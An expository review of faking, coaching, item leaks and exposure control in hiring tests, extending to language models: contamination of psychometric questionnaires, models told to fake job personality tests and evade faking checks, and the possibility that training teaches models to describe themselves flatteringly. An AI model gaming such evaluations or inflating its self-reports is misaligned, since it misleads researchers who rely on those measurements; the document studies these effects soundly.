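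A further argument by Hausknecht is less convincing. Candidates who first scored one standard deviation below their group's mean on a scale gained 0.98 standard deviations on average, while those who first scored one above it lost 0.42. He accepts that regression to the mean explains part of this, but takes the larger change among low scorers as a sign that people worked on their weak points. However, regression would produce the same two numbers if everyone's score also rose by 0.28. A gap of one standard deviation from the mean would only have to shrink to 0.30 on the retest, which adds 0.70 to low scores and takes 0.70 from high ones. The larger change among low scorers therefore only shows that scores rose on average.

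That figure of 0.30 is very low for a personality test, though. Correlations between first and second scores averaged 0.35 for candidates who had failed and 0.50 for those who had passed, even though those who had passed waited longer to retake the test (20.6 months compared with 11.8). So among the people who had failed, retaking the test changed their ranking as well as raising their scores, as we would expect if some changed their answers more than others. The difference between the two correlations is uncertain because only 56 people were in the group that passed.

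### A rumour at a retailer

The best field evidence of coaching also comes from Landers and colleagues. They analysed the answers that 32,311 applicants for managerial jobs at the retailer gave on the online personality test over several years. Some applicants answered every statement with a 1 or a 5, the two ends of the rating scale. Landers and colleagues called this blatant extreme responding.

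An applicant who chooses an extreme answer to every statement, and gets every direction right, receives the highest possible score on every trait. The strategy is easy to pass on because it fits into one sentence. Honest people would almost never do this by accident. Even someone who chose an extreme answer 80 per cent of the time, independently for each statement, would do so on all 50 statements of a questionnaire only about once in 70,000 attempts.

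Over time, extreme-only answering became more common among internal applicants but not among outsiders. A change in the test or its wording would have affected the outsiders too. Internal applicants who failed and tried again used the strategy more than they had before, and more than the main sample did. Landers and colleagues concluded that a coaching rumour was probably spreading among employees, though nobody recorded what employees told one another. A warning that the retailer later added to the test seemed to slow its spread.

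The strategy isn't unique to this retailer. Levashina, Weekley and colleagues (2014), in *Using Blatant Extreme Responding for Detecting Faking in High‐stakes Selection*, found it more often among applicants than among current employees in data on 358,033 people. Those who used it also tended to claim more of the rare virtues listed on a scale designed to catch faking. By contrast, few of the students studied by Röhner and colleagues reported giving extreme answers throughout. The students had to come up with their own strategy and often worried about overdoing it, whereas someone who hears from a colleague that extreme answers work has less reason to hold back.

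Field studies like these can't separate the effect of advice from the effect of wanting the job, because the employees who seek advice may be the ones who want promotion most. A controlled experiment can do so by randomly assigning people to answer honestly, to try to make a good impression without help, or to try after coaching. The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of the coaching. Comparing the third group only with the first would also count what people could have worked out for themselves. Psychologists have studied coaching on integrity tests, which employers use to predict theft and other misconduct, and Alliger and Dwight published a meta-analysis on faking and coaching in 2000.

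### Working out what a test measures

Applicants without a coach have to work out for themselves what the employer is looking for. Psychologists call this the ability to identify criteria. On a personality test with the invented statement "I would rather phone a stranger than send an e-mail", an applicant first has to recognise that the statement is about extraversion, and then decide whether this employer wants extraverts. A call centre probably does, but an archive may not.

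If this takes reasoning, more intelligent applicants should do it better. That would explain why personality scores correlate more strongly with cognitive ability in hiring than outside it. *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores* (Schilling, Becker and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern across 115 samples with 46,265 people. After corrections for measurement error and for samples with a narrow range of ability, the correlation for conscientiousness was 0.00 outside hiring and 0.13 in hiring. For emotional stability, it was 0.04 outside hiring and 0.18 in hiring.

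The correlations were even higher in laboratory studies, where people are told to fake or to imagine that they are applying for a job. The correlation between cognitive ability and conscientiousness was 0.25 in the laboratory and 0.08 among real applicants. Schilling and colleagues suggest that this is because laboratory instructions give everyone much the same motive, so differences in skill show up more clearly, whereas real applicants also differ in how much they want to fake. Ability accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in conscientiousness scores in the laboratory and less than 1 per cent among real applicants.

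The effect among real applicants may also be small because two tendencies partly cancel out. Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, in *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well*, mention studies suggesting that more intelligent people fake less because they don't need to. If they fake less often but more skilfully, their average score could be close to everyone else's.

Forced-choice tests may give clever applicants a larger advantage than tests that have people rate one statement at a time. When the options look equally attractive, an applicant who is faking has to work out which trait matters most for the job. In selection settings, the correlation between ability and conscientiousness was 0.31 on forced-choice tests and 0.12 on rating tests. But the forced-choice figure comes from only seven samples with 1,375 people, and for emotional stability the correlation with ability was higher on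 the rating tests.

Schilling and colleagues expected verbal ability to matter most, but in selection its correlation with conscientiousness was slightly negative (−0.05), while the correlation for nonverbal ability was 0.09. They suggest that people need to see the pattern behind the statements, and understanding the words doesn't seem to be the hard part. The whole analysis infers faking from higher correlations, which is a weakness. Most of the laboratory studies had tested the same people twice, once answering honestly and once as applicants, but fewer than a fifth of them reported how ability correlated with faking itself.

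Coaching could make this ability less important. An applicant told by a colleague to answer only 1 or 5 still has to choose the right end of the scale, but no longer has to judge how far to go. Levashina, Weekley and colleagues found that people with higher mental ability were only slightly more likely to answer this way, while people with lower ability claimed rare virtues more often, which is a cruder way to look good.

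### Practice, coaching and feedback in a language model

A language model that takes each test in a new conversation can't show an ordinary practice effect, unless the product around it stores notes from previous conversations. Earlier statements in the same prompt might affect a model the way practice affects people, instructions in the prompt might act like coaching, and rewards during post-training might act like feedback. The comparisons that follow are inferred from how models work, not from experiments.

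Regression to the mean carries over most directly to language models, because it requires only that scores vary by chance. If a researcher tests 20 models once each and then retests the five with the lowest agreeableness scores, those five will probably score higher on average. The researcher can correct for this much more easily than with people, by repeating the test many times in new conversations and averaging each model's scores.

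Earlier statements in the same prompt resemble practice in that they reveal what the test is about. After ten statements about tidiness and deadlines, the eleventh is easier to recognise as a measure of conscientiousness. But the prompt also contains the model's earlier answers, and the model may continue their pattern. If its rating of a single statement varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of ten independent ratings has a standard deviation of only about 0.32. If the model copies its first rating onto the other nine statements, the average has a standard deviation of a full point, even though the ten answers agree so well that the scale looks very reliable. The model also doesn't fail a test between one statement and the next, whereas the people whose scores rose at the hotels and casinos had failed. To measure the effect of earlier statements,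 a researcher can compare answers from one conversation with answers from separate ones, and vary the order of the statements.

An instruction in the prompt is closer to coaching. It can tell the model which trait a questionnaire measures or which answers an employer prefers, and researchers have coached ChatGPT in this way. A coached applicant already wants the job and can ignore the advice, but an instruction gives a model trained to follow instructions both the advice and a reason to act on it. A higher score might then show only that the model follows instructions well or is playing a part, not what it would do without the instruction. Advice can also spread through a company by word of mouth, whereas an instruction in one conversation reaches other models only if someone puts it into their prompts or it enters their training data, as a published scoring key might.

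The ability to identify criteria is harder to interpret in models than in applicants. An applicant who recognises that a statement measures extraversion has usually worked it out, but a model's training data may have included the statement and its scoring key. If more capable models are better at recognising a test and choosing attractive answers, they could score higher on agreeableness without treating people any better. A researcher could check part of this by asking models which trait each of a set of newly written statements measures, and testing whether the models that answer more accurately also describe themselves more favourably.

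Rewards in post-training only partly resemble the feedback a candidate gets. They make highly rated replies more likely, and Hausknecht explains his candidates' behaviour similarly, by the old psychological principle that people repeat what brings a good result and drop what brings a bad one. But a rejected candidate gets one result, thinks about what went wrong and can still remember the honest answer. Training changes the model itself over a great many replies, most of which have nothing to do with personality tests, and there may be no earlier answer left for it to remember.

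This makes a rise in scores harder to interpret than it is with people. Hausknecht could argue that his candidates had changed their answers and not their personalities, because adults' personalities change little in ten months. Developers can change a model's behaviour much faster, and often intend to. If a new version scores half a point higher on agreeableness, training may have taught it to describe itself more flatteringly, or it may have become more considerate towards users. A second questionnaire won't settle this, because training could have changed those answers too. The researcher has to compare how the two versions behave towards users, for example when a user is rude or makes a mistake.

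## What happens when a test's items and scoring become public?

A leak can ruin an ability test, because anyone who sees the questions in advance can learn the answers. It does less damage to a personality test, because most applicants can already tell which answer looks good. Psychologists still try to limit item exposure, which is how widely test takers know a test's items or scoring key. Researchers who test language models often can't, because many of the questionnaires they use have been on the web for years.

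### Four things that can leak

Suppose the earlier statement "I leave my tax papers until the last evening" appears on a test for trainee bookkeepers. Its wording can leak, as can the trait it measures (conscientiousness) and the scoring key, which turns a rating of 4 into a 2. Applicants may also find out which profile the employer wants, such as high conscientiousness and average extraversion.

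Seeing the wording alone in advance helps applicants little. It gives them time to prepare an answer, but they would have read the statement during the test anyway and could have disagreed with it then. They can usually guess which trait a statement measures and which answer raises the score, as the students' reports to Röhner and colleagues suggest. The employer's preferred profile is harder to guess from the wording. At the hotels and casinos that Hausknecht studied, only four of the eight personality scales counted towards the pass mark, and the wording did not show which four.

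Ability items have factually correct answers, whereas personality items do not, as Glaze (2009) points out in *The Magnitude and Extent of Malfeasance on Unproctored Internet–Based Tests*. Do (2010), in *Test Coaching on Assessments of Cognitive Constructs*, gives a typical ability item, which asks how the series 5, 7, 14, 16, 32, 34, 68 continues. The rule is to add 2 and then double, so the next number is 70. Someone who would never have found the rule can get the point by remembering "70", and the item then measures only whether they had heard the answer. Glaze also expected few applicants to seek outside help with a personality test, because they trust their own idea of an attractive profile.

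Some personality tests depend on secrecy. A publisher can key items empirically, which means giving points for whichever answer good workers tend to choose, even if it has no obvious connection to the job. If safe drivers tended to prefer baths to showers, "I prefer baths" would earn points on a test for drivers, and few applicants would guess that without the key. An impression management scale, which detects applicants who claim virtues that hardly anyone has, also loses much of its value once applicants know which statements it uses.

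### When test takers share questions

The large leaks that Do describes all involve tests with right answers. Kaplan, a tutoring company, used 20 test takers to reconstruct a significant part of the computerised Graduate Record Examination, an American admissions test for graduate study. A judge ordered another company to pay $11.9 million for copying questions from the bar exam. Websites that collect questions from computing certification exams had most of one item bank after about eight months. On a smaller scale, some dental students in New Jersey told classmates which exam questions to memorise and planned to give the collection to the next year's class.

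Hiring tests are easier to compromise than admissions tests, according to Do. Applicants don't pay to take them, so employers have less money for new items. Hiring tests also tend to have fewer items and to use the same ones for longer.

Do ran an experiment to see how much an informal exchange helps test takers. In it, 400 psychology undergraduates took two forms of a reasoning test, each with 15 numerical and 15 verbal questions. In the sharing condition, 247 students sat in groups of two to six. About half of each group took Form A first and the rest took Form B. The group then talked for five minutes, and each student took the other form, which someone in the group had usually just seen. The 153 students in the control group took both forms without talking.

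On the second form, the students who had shared information scored higher by 0.27 standard deviations on the numerical questions and 0.51 on the verbal ones. But they had scored slightly higher before anyone talked. Comparing how much each student's score changed between the two forms accounts for that difference and reduces the effects to 0.13 and 0.32. The numerical effect is then not statistically significant.

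Most of the remaining difference arose because the control group's scores fell by 0.7 to 1.0 points out of 30, which Do attributes partly to fatigue. The students who had talked gained only about half a point. Their conversation also gave them a five-minute break, which the control group apparently didn't get, so some of the benefit may have come from rest rather than from what they told each other.

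Organised leaks can have larger effects. In an earlier experiment by Do and colleagues, participants got a cheat sheet with either right or wrong answers, and their scores differed from a control group's by a moderate to large amount. They relied on the sheet more than on their own ability, however hard the question was. Someone who buys a wrong answer key may therefore score lower than they would have without it.

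Do knew of no study of item sharing in hiring, even for ability tests. Even less evidence exists on leaked personality items. There seems to be no experiment in which some people see the statements or the key of a personality test in advance and others don't. The closest evidence is the coaching rumour at the retailer studied by Landers and colleagues, but that advice worked without knowledge of any of the items.

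### Taking the test at home

Many employers let applicants take tests online without a supervisor, which makes it easier to copy questions or ask a friend for help. Glaze studied people who had taken an ability test and a personality test this way for a large testing firm. Of the 9,426 people invited to retake both tests, 296 did so, at least a year later and only for research. The first time, 252 of them had been applicants and 44 had been employees whose company wanted a profile of them. Arthur and colleagues, including Glaze, reported on the same sample in a 2010 journal article.

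The average score of all 296 people rose by 0.39 standard deviations when they retook the ability test with nothing at stake, whereas scores should have fallen if applicants had cheated the first time. Only 7.8 per cent of people scored lower by more than the margin Glaze allowed for error, and Glaze treats this figure as the upper limit for cheating. Cheating could have been more common than that, because practice can hide it. Someone who got five answers from a friend the first time and gained five by practice the second time would show no change.

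The employees had little reason to cheat, so their gain of 0.57 is a rough estimate of the effect of practice. The applicants gained only 0.36, and we would expect a smaller gain if some of them had cheated. With just 44 employees, however, the difference was not statistically significant. The study found no sign of widespread cheating, but it could easily have missed a moderate amount.

The personality scores fell the second time, as expected from faking. Among applicants, the drop was 0.72 for conscientiousness and for emotional stability, 0.66 for agreeableness and 0.31 for extraversion. These figures are fairly close to those in Hu and Connelly's meta-analysis. Glaze concluded that people distort their answers about as much at home as under supervision. This is plausible, because a supervisor can spot a phone or a sheet of notes but can't tell whether someone who claims to enjoy tidying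 up really does.

The sample is a weakness because only 3 per cent of those invited took part, and people who had cheated had good reason to decline. The study also can't show what a leak would do. The ability test had 120 questions and a 20-minute limit, which left little time to look things up. As Glaze notes, such a limit does little against people who already know the questions, and the study didn't measure who already knew them.

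Nye, Do and colleagues (2008) compared unsupervised and supervised versions of a perceptual speed test among 856 job applicants from nine European countries and found no evidence of cheating. Such tests consist of many easy tasks to be done quickly, so memorised answers are probably of limited use. Oud, Bloemers and van Dam, in *Cheating on Unproctored Internet Intelligence Tests*, accept that people cheat on unsupervised ability tests, but say that little is known about how they do it and how much it helps. Comparisons of personality tests, such as *Psychometric comparison of paper-and-pencil and online personality assessments in a selection setting* (2009), also examine the effect of removing the supervisor rather than the effect of making the items public.

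### How test publishers protect their items

The oldest protection is to restrict access to the test. Commercial publishers often sell personality tests only to qualified buyers and do the scoring themselves, so the scoring key never leaves the company. Testing organisations also limit how often they reuse a form and how often a candidate may retake it, as *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm* explains.

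Publishers can also write parallel forms, which are different sets of items meant to measure the same thing equally well. Someone who has seen Form A then gets Form B. The publisher has to pay for writing the extra items and for equating the forms, which means adjusting the scores so that a 25 on one means the same as a 25 on the other. Employers often have only a few forms, or just one, as Do notes. Publishers can go further with an item bank, a large stock of items from which a computer puts together a different test for each person.

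In supervised verification, applicants who do well enough on a test at home take a full or shortened test again at the employer's office. A much lower score the second time suggests that somebody helped them the first time. Practice makes the two scores harder to compare, since a meta-analysis that Glaze cites found that people gain about a quarter of a standard deviation when they retake an ability test. Verification is even weaker for personality tests, because applicants can repeat their flattering answers in the office.

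### Capping how often an item appears

Item banks work best with a limit on how often each item appears, especially in adaptive tests. In an adaptive test, the computer uses the person's earlier answers to choose the next item likely to reveal most about their level. Some items are more informative than others, so the computer keeps choosing them. Georgiadou, Triantafillou and Economides (2007), in *A review of item exposure control strategies for computerized adaptive testing*, describe this overuse as a consequence of how adaptive testing works.

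The best-known remedy is the Sympson-Hetter method, named after the two researchers who proposed it in 1985. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) describes it as a probability filter between choosing an item and showing it. The share of people who see an item is

P(shown) = P(picked) × P(shown if picked)

Suppose that the computer would pick a certain item for 60 per cent of test takers, and the publisher wants no more than 20 per cent to see it. Then

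P(shown if picked) = 0.20 / 0.60 = 1/3

Out of 1,000 people, the computer picks the item for 600. After a random draw, about 200 of them see it, and the other 400 get the next-best item. If that is the same item for all 400, and the computer already picks it for 150 others, 55 per cent of people will see it. This second item then needs its own filter, which moves people on to a third. Publishers therefore set the filters by simulating the test repeatedly until every item stays near its limit.

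An older method, the "4-3-2-1" procedure, finds the four best items at each point in the test and shows one of them, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent from best to fourth best. It treats all items alike, and *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* criticises it for giving too little protection to the most popular ones. Counting only the times it ranks first, the item in the example would be shown to 24 per cent of people (0.60 × 0.40). Van der Linden and Choi, in *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, work on a newer approach, which makes items unavailable at random and automatically updates the probabilities to keep each item's exposure below a set limit.

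*S2A3: Thompson Sampling and Stochastic Exposure Control for High-Stakes CATs* (2026) describes a system that aims to show no item to more than 1 per cent of test takers. In 100,000 simulated sessions of each of two vocabulary tests, the most frequently shown item appeared in 1.09 to 1.24 per cent of sessions, slightly above the limit.

Showing each item to at most 1 per cent of test takers protects a test far better than a 20 per cent limit. Suppose 20 people set out to reconstruct an item bank, as in the Kaplan case, and remember everything they see. The chance that at least one of them sees a given item is 99 per cent (1 − 0.80²⁰) if the item appears for 20 per cent of test takers, and 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰) if it appears for 1 per cent.

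The stricter limit also needs a much larger bank. If each person answers 30 items, the exposure rates of all the items in the bank must add up to 30. A limit of 20 per cent therefore requires at least 30 / 0.20 = 150 items, and a limit of 1 per cent requires at least 3,000. Few employers have nearly that many items, which is why Do doubts that exposure caps can help them much.

### What language models know about published questionnaires

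Leaked test items reach only some human applicants, often through someone's faulty memory. A language model's training data can contain the exact text and the scoring key, along with journal articles that report how people usually answer. Researchers call this contamination. The exposure is then the same in every conversation with the model, although the model may not be able to reproduce everything in its training data.

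Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tried to measure how much models know about psychometric questionnaires. They tested 21 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Qwen and GLM families. They used four questionnaires that are free for academic research: the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire on what people consider important in life, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire on moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty, and the Short Dark Triad on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model did five tasks three times.

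Two of the tasks concern the items' wording. In the recall task, Han and colleagues gave the model the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, and the model had to write out the item. They turned its answer and the original into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and computed how similar these were. The average similarity was 0.31, where identical texts score 1. In the missing-word task, the model had to fill in an item's most informative word, given the rest of the item. On average, the models got 39 per cent of the words right.

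The next two tasks tested whether models knew how the questionnaires are scored. In the first, the model saw an item and a list of the traits the questionnaire measures, and had to name the trait that item measures. Han and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (how many of the items a model assigned to a trait belong there) and recall (how many of the trait's items it found). For example, if a model assigns ten items to extraversion, including all eight that belong there, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 1, and its F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) = 0.89. The models averaged 0.94 across all traits and questionnaires, while guessing among five traits would give about 0.20.

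In the other scoring task, each model received an item, its trait and the response options, and had to assign points to each option. This requires reversing the points for negatively keyed items. The models were off by 0.44 points on average, compared with 1.60 for random guessing on a five-point scale.

Finally, Han and colleagues gave the model an item, its trait and a target score, and told it to choose the option that would produce that score. They used the lowest, middle and highest scores as targets. Someone who picks at random on a five-point scale misses a target of 1 or 5 by 2 points on average, and a target of 3 by 1.2 points, so the average error by chance is

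(2 + 1.2 + 2) / 3 = 1.73

The average error of the 21 models was 0.45. GPT-5, the OpenAI model released in August 2025, had an error of 0.10 across the four questionnaires. Nearly all of that error came from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and GPT-5 made almost no errors on the BFI-44.

### Memory or understanding?

A model could do well on most of Han and colleagues' five tasks without ever having seen the questionnaire, though they treat success on all five as a sign of contamination. Their recall task gives the best evidence on this, because they also compared each item with a short general description of the trait it measures. On average, the models' attempts to recall the items were no closer to the actual wording than these descriptions were (similarity of 0.31 versus 0.32).

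The average hides large differences between models, as the results for the BFI-44 show.

| Task (BFI-44) | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling an item (similarity) | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.32 (trait description) |
| Supplying the missing word (share right) | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.16 (low-scoring models) |
| Naming the trait (F1) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.20 (chance) |
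| Scoring the options (error in points) | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.60 (chance) |
| Hitting a target score (error in points) | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.73 (chance) |

GPT-5 has almost certainly memorized much of the BFI-44. Han and colleagues had another model grade how closely the items GPT-5 recalled matched the originals, on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-5 averaged 5.74, which is close to word for word. It declined to answer in 14 per cent of its attempts.

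Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, recalled the items poorly. Its attempts resembled the originals less than the trait descriptions did, and received an average grade of only 1.59. Yet it named the traits, scored the options and hit the targets almost as well as GPT-5. So a model can do these three tasks without remembering the items, as long as it understands a sentence such as "I lay out my clothes the night before" well enough to see that it describes an organised person. The prompts make this easier by listing the possible traits in one task and naming the right one in the other two.

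Comparing the questionnaires also suggests that naming the right trait doesn't depend mainly on having memorised the items. Recall was worst for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, at 0.17 compared with 0.30 for the general descriptions. But the models still named the right moral concern with an F1 score of 0.95, about as well as they named traits on the better-known BFI-44. If memorisation were the main reason, we would expect the two scores to differ more.

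The missing-word task has a similar problem, because a model could fill the gap in "I lay out my ____ the night before" just by knowing English. Han and colleagues had no model they could be sure had never seen the questionnaires, so they used the low end of the 21 models' scores as a rough baseline. That baseline was 0.16 for the BFI-44 but 0.41 for the values questionnaire, perhaps because the longer portraits make the missing word easier to guess.

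The recall task could also underestimate memory. Models had to recall each item by its number, so a model that knew all 44 statements but not their order would do badly. Some models mostly refused to answer, and Han and colleagues removed the refusals before computing similarity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 98.5 per cent of the time on the BFI-44, leaving two answers out of 132. Claude Sonnet 4.5's similarity of 0.95 on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the highest in the study, is based on three answers out of 96. A refusal may mean that the model doesn't know the text, or that its developer trained it not to reproduce published material.

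Knowing the scoring key and using it are also separate skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the options on the BFI-44 perfectly but missed the target scores by 0.46 points on average. Llama 3.1 405B had an error of 2.25 when scoring the options, which is worse than chance. Scoring every item backwards would give an error of 2.4, so Llama probably got the direction wrong most of the time, although it usually named the right trait.

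Testing models on new items would help to separate memory from understanding. Researchers could write 44 new statements about the same five traits, check with human readers that they are as clear as the published ones, and give the models the same tasks. If a model named the traits with an F1 score of 0.96 on the published items and 0.95 on the new ones, nearly all of its success would be due to understanding. If its score fell to 0.70 on the new items, memory would explain much more of its success on the published ones.

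The results show that most of these models understand how the questionnaires work, and that GPT-5 and perhaps a few others have also memorised one or more of them. Larger models in the same family tended to do better, so later models may well recall more. None of the five tasks asked the models to describe themselves, so the results don't show whether they use this knowledge to distort their answers.

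### Which protections still work after training

Supervision loses most of its purpose when a language model takes the test. A researcher can turn off web search, which is like taking away an applicant's phone, and record exactly which version of the model took the test. But supervision can't stop the model from using anything it has already learned about the test, because that knowledge is part of the model.

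Exposure caps don't help with published items either. They protect tests taken by people because each person sees only a small part of the item bank, but a model trained on a published bank may have seen every item, however few the researcher asks. Keeping the scoring key secret also achieves little, because a small model like Qwen3-14B can work out the key from the statement and the name of the trait.

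Unpublished items protect against memorisation for as long as they stay unpublished. The training data for a given version of a model ends at some date, so a researcher who writes new items after that date can be certain that the version was not trained on them. An employer can't be as sure that an applicant hasn't seen the items. But if the researcher prints the items in an appendix or uploads them with the data, that certainty no longer extends to the next version.

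Testing a model can leak the items. When researchers send items to a model over the internet, the developer receives them and may store them. If the developer trains on stored conversations, later versions of the model could learn the items. Researchers can avoid this by using a model that runs on their own computers or a service whose terms rule out such training. A cap would help somewhat, because sending only part of an unpublished bank in each test puts fewer items at risk.

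Parallel forms are useful mainly for finding out whether memorised wording affects the scores. Suppose a model rates itself 4.6 out of 5 on a published agreeableness scale and 4.2 on a new one. If the two scales are equally easy to agree with, familiarity with the published items has added 0.4 points. This condition is hard to check because psychologists normally equate two forms by giving both to people who have seen neither, and many models may already know the published form. Researchers would have to equate the forms on people and assume that the result holds for models.

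If the two scores are the same, memorised wording probably isn't the reason, but the model may still have recognised what both scales measure. New wording can't prevent that, because a model that has never seen the statement "I thank the bus driver" can still recognise that agreeing with it sounds friendly. New problems do protect a mathematics test, because the model has to work out answers it hasn't seen.

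Items would remain more useful after publication if the better answer were hard to see. Forced-choice questionnaires try to hide it by pairing statements that look equally attractive, though researchers have built such tests for models from public items too. Empirical keying is another possibility, but it requires a record of how respondents behave. A publisher can compare the answers of thousands of drivers with their accident records. A researcher with 20 models and 100 candidate statements would find about five statements that correlated with the models' conduct at the 5 per cent significance level by chance alone. Twenty models would be too few to tell these statements from the useful ones.

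## How well do language models fake when they are told to?

Language models told to fake a personality test for a job do it about as well as people, and GPT-4 once did it much better. An applicant can paste a job description and a questionnaire into a chatbot and copy out its answers, without having to guess what each statement measures or what the employer wants. Personnel psychologists have mostly studied this use of models. So far, there is little sign that it has raised applicants' scores.

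### GPT-4 against students

In *Can a computer outfake a human?*, Phillips and Robie (2023) gave two personality tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper, a commercial writing tool. One was a single-stimulus test, which people find fairly easy to fake, and the other was a forced-choice test, which is harder to fake. They told each model to give the best answers for a particular job description, then compared the results with those of students they had also told to fake.

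Most of the models matched or beat the students on the single-stimulus test but had more trouble with the forced-choice test. GPT-4 did best on both. On average, it faked better than 99.6 per cent of the students on the single-stimulus test and 91.8 per cent on the forced-choice test. If the students' scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4 scored about 2.65 and 1.39 standard deviations above their average. Both gaps are far larger than the half a standard deviation by which applicants typically inflate their scores, even though the students were faking too.

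In Canadian HR Reporter's *Do hiring managers have to worry about faked personality tests?*, Phillips also puts GPT-4 at the 85th percentile of students for extraversion and the 98th for conscientiousness, or effect sizes of about 1.04 and 2.05. She doesn't say which test she is citing, but the two percentiles average 91.5, so it may well be the forced-choice test.

The effect sizes are rough because scores can't exceed the top of the rating scale. If students told to fake average 4.2 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a perfect score is only 1.6 standard deviations above their average. A model that gives the top answer every time could still beat 99.6 per cent of them if hardly any student does the same. So the percentile may mostly show that GPT-4 faked more thoroughly than the students, who often hold back for fear of overdoing it.

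The models' answers also fitted the job less precisely when the researchers reset the model before each item, according to *Faking Personality Assessment*, a review by the test publisher Hogrefe.

In a second study, published in 2024, Phillips and Robie used tests of conscientiousness and integrity with 655 business students. Akhtar reports in *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?* that ChatGPT models again produced more favourable profiles than the students, and that a forced-choice test built from phrases was harder to fake than ratings. Akhtar runs a company that sells forced-choice tests, but Hogrefe describes the results the same way. Hogrefe adds that the models did worse on integrity, perhaps because their training data contain less about it.

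Newer models have replaced all four models in the first study, so its results show what applicants could get from a chatbot in 2023 and probably understate what applicants could get now.

### The best answer for the job

A higher score on a personality test doesn't always mean better faking. In *The “g” in Faking*, Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018) distinguish how much people change their answers from how well they fake. They used expert ratings of occupations to work out the best personality profile for each of three common jobs, then scored people's faked answers by how close they came to that profile.

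For example, suppose that the ideal archivist scores 4.5 out of 5 on conscientiousness and 3.0 on extraversion. One applicant fakes a 5 on both. Another fakes 4.2 and 3.4. The distances from the ideal are

√(0.5² + 2.0²) = 2.06 and √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.50

The second applicant faked better, even though the first exaggerated more. A chatbot that simply picks the nicest-sounding answer would resemble the first.

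Strong models now have little trouble producing a target score on a personality test. In tests by Han and colleagues, who told the models which score to aim for, GPT-5 almost always found the answer that would produce that score on the Big Five Inventory. An applicant's chatbot, however, has to infer the target from a job description, which may include a phrase like "a dynamic team player" whether or not the employer rewards extraversion.

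### Faking without getting caught

An employer may also check for faking, so a good faker has to look suitable without looking suspicious. Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, compared people with ChatGPT on this in two experiments. In each, 100 working adults, recruited through the research platform Prolific, and 100 runs of ChatGPT had to present themselves as favourably as possible for a specific job.

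The researchers used an impression management scale and an overclaiming questionnaire as checks. The questionnaire asks respondents which things they have heard of, including some that don't exist. The researchers also tested the effect of coaching, which here meant telling respondents that the test contained tools for detecting faking. In Landers and colleagues' study, by contrast, the advice that seems to have spread at the retailer told people how to get a high score.

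Without coaching, ChatGPT raised some job-relevant scores but didn't consistently do better than people. Coaching barely lowered impression management scores for either group. It did lower ChatGPT's overclaiming, and Hogrefe reports that the model and the people then no longer differed meaningfully. This implies that ChatGPT had claimed to know more invented things than people did before the researchers warned it.

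The two checks may have responded differently because an impression management scale is harder to pass while following the instruction to make the best possible impression. The respondent has to admit to common faults to pass it, whereas someone who learns that a list contains invented names can stop claiming to know the doubtful ones and still look good on everything else.

GPT-4's large lead over students is hard to reconcile with ChatGPT's mixed results against working adults. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a lead of even one standard deviation would have been obvious with groups of this size. The choice of human comparison group may matter more, since working adults have probably applied for more jobs than students and may know better what employers look for. The studies also differed in the traits they measured and perhaps in the version of the model. Whether a model fakes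 better than people depends on which people it is compared with, and neither the students nor the paid online participants were competing for a real job.

### A hundred runs of one model

The 100 runs of ChatGPT all come from one model, and they differ because the program picks its words partly at random. They are therefore not independent respondents in the way the 100 adults are, since each adult brings a different personality, work history and idea of the job.

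Suppose the adults average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the runs average 65 with a standard deviation of 2. The standard error, or how far an average is likely to be off by chance, is 10 / √100 = 1.0 for the adults and 2 / √100 = 0.2 for the runs. The model's average is five times as precise, but only as an estimate of how that version of ChatGPT scores with that prompt. If a reworded prompt would have produced an average of 60, another thousand runs with the original wording would not reveal it.

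The small spread also makes the effect size depend more on the choice of divisor. Dividing the 5-point difference by the adults' standard deviation gives 0.50, while dividing by the combined standard deviation of the two groups, √((10² + 2²) / 2) = 7.2, gives 0.69. The second figure is larger only because the model's answers vary less from run to run.

Repeated runs are still useful because a single answer might be a fluke, but to draw conclusions about language models in general, researchers need to vary the models, the prompts and the job descriptions. An applicant who uses ChatGPT once gets one of those runs. Since the runs differ so little, an employer would receive nearly the same profile from many applicants who used the same chatbot and the same job description.

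### Applicants' scores since ChatGPT

If many applicants were getting effective help from chatbots, average scores should have risen after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool (2026) looked for such a rise in employers' records of two cognitive tests and one personality test. According to Akhtar, the records covered more than a million applicants over the 27 months before and after the release. The changes in scores were statistically significant, as even tiny changes are in samples this large, but they were close to zero and inconsistent in direction. Younger applicants, who use chatbots more, showed no meaningful gains either.

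This is good evidence against widespread and effective cheating on those three tests. It doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-4 can fake well, because several things have to happen before that ability raises the average score.

A chatbot can help applicants fake only if they use it. Hogrefe cites surveys in which 29 to 38 per cent of people said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI to help them complete recruitment assessments, but using it during a test is harder than saying they might. As Akhtar explains, Dabdoub and Pool point out that their cognitive test was timed and their personality items appeared one at a time, so copying each item into a chatbot would have been tedious.

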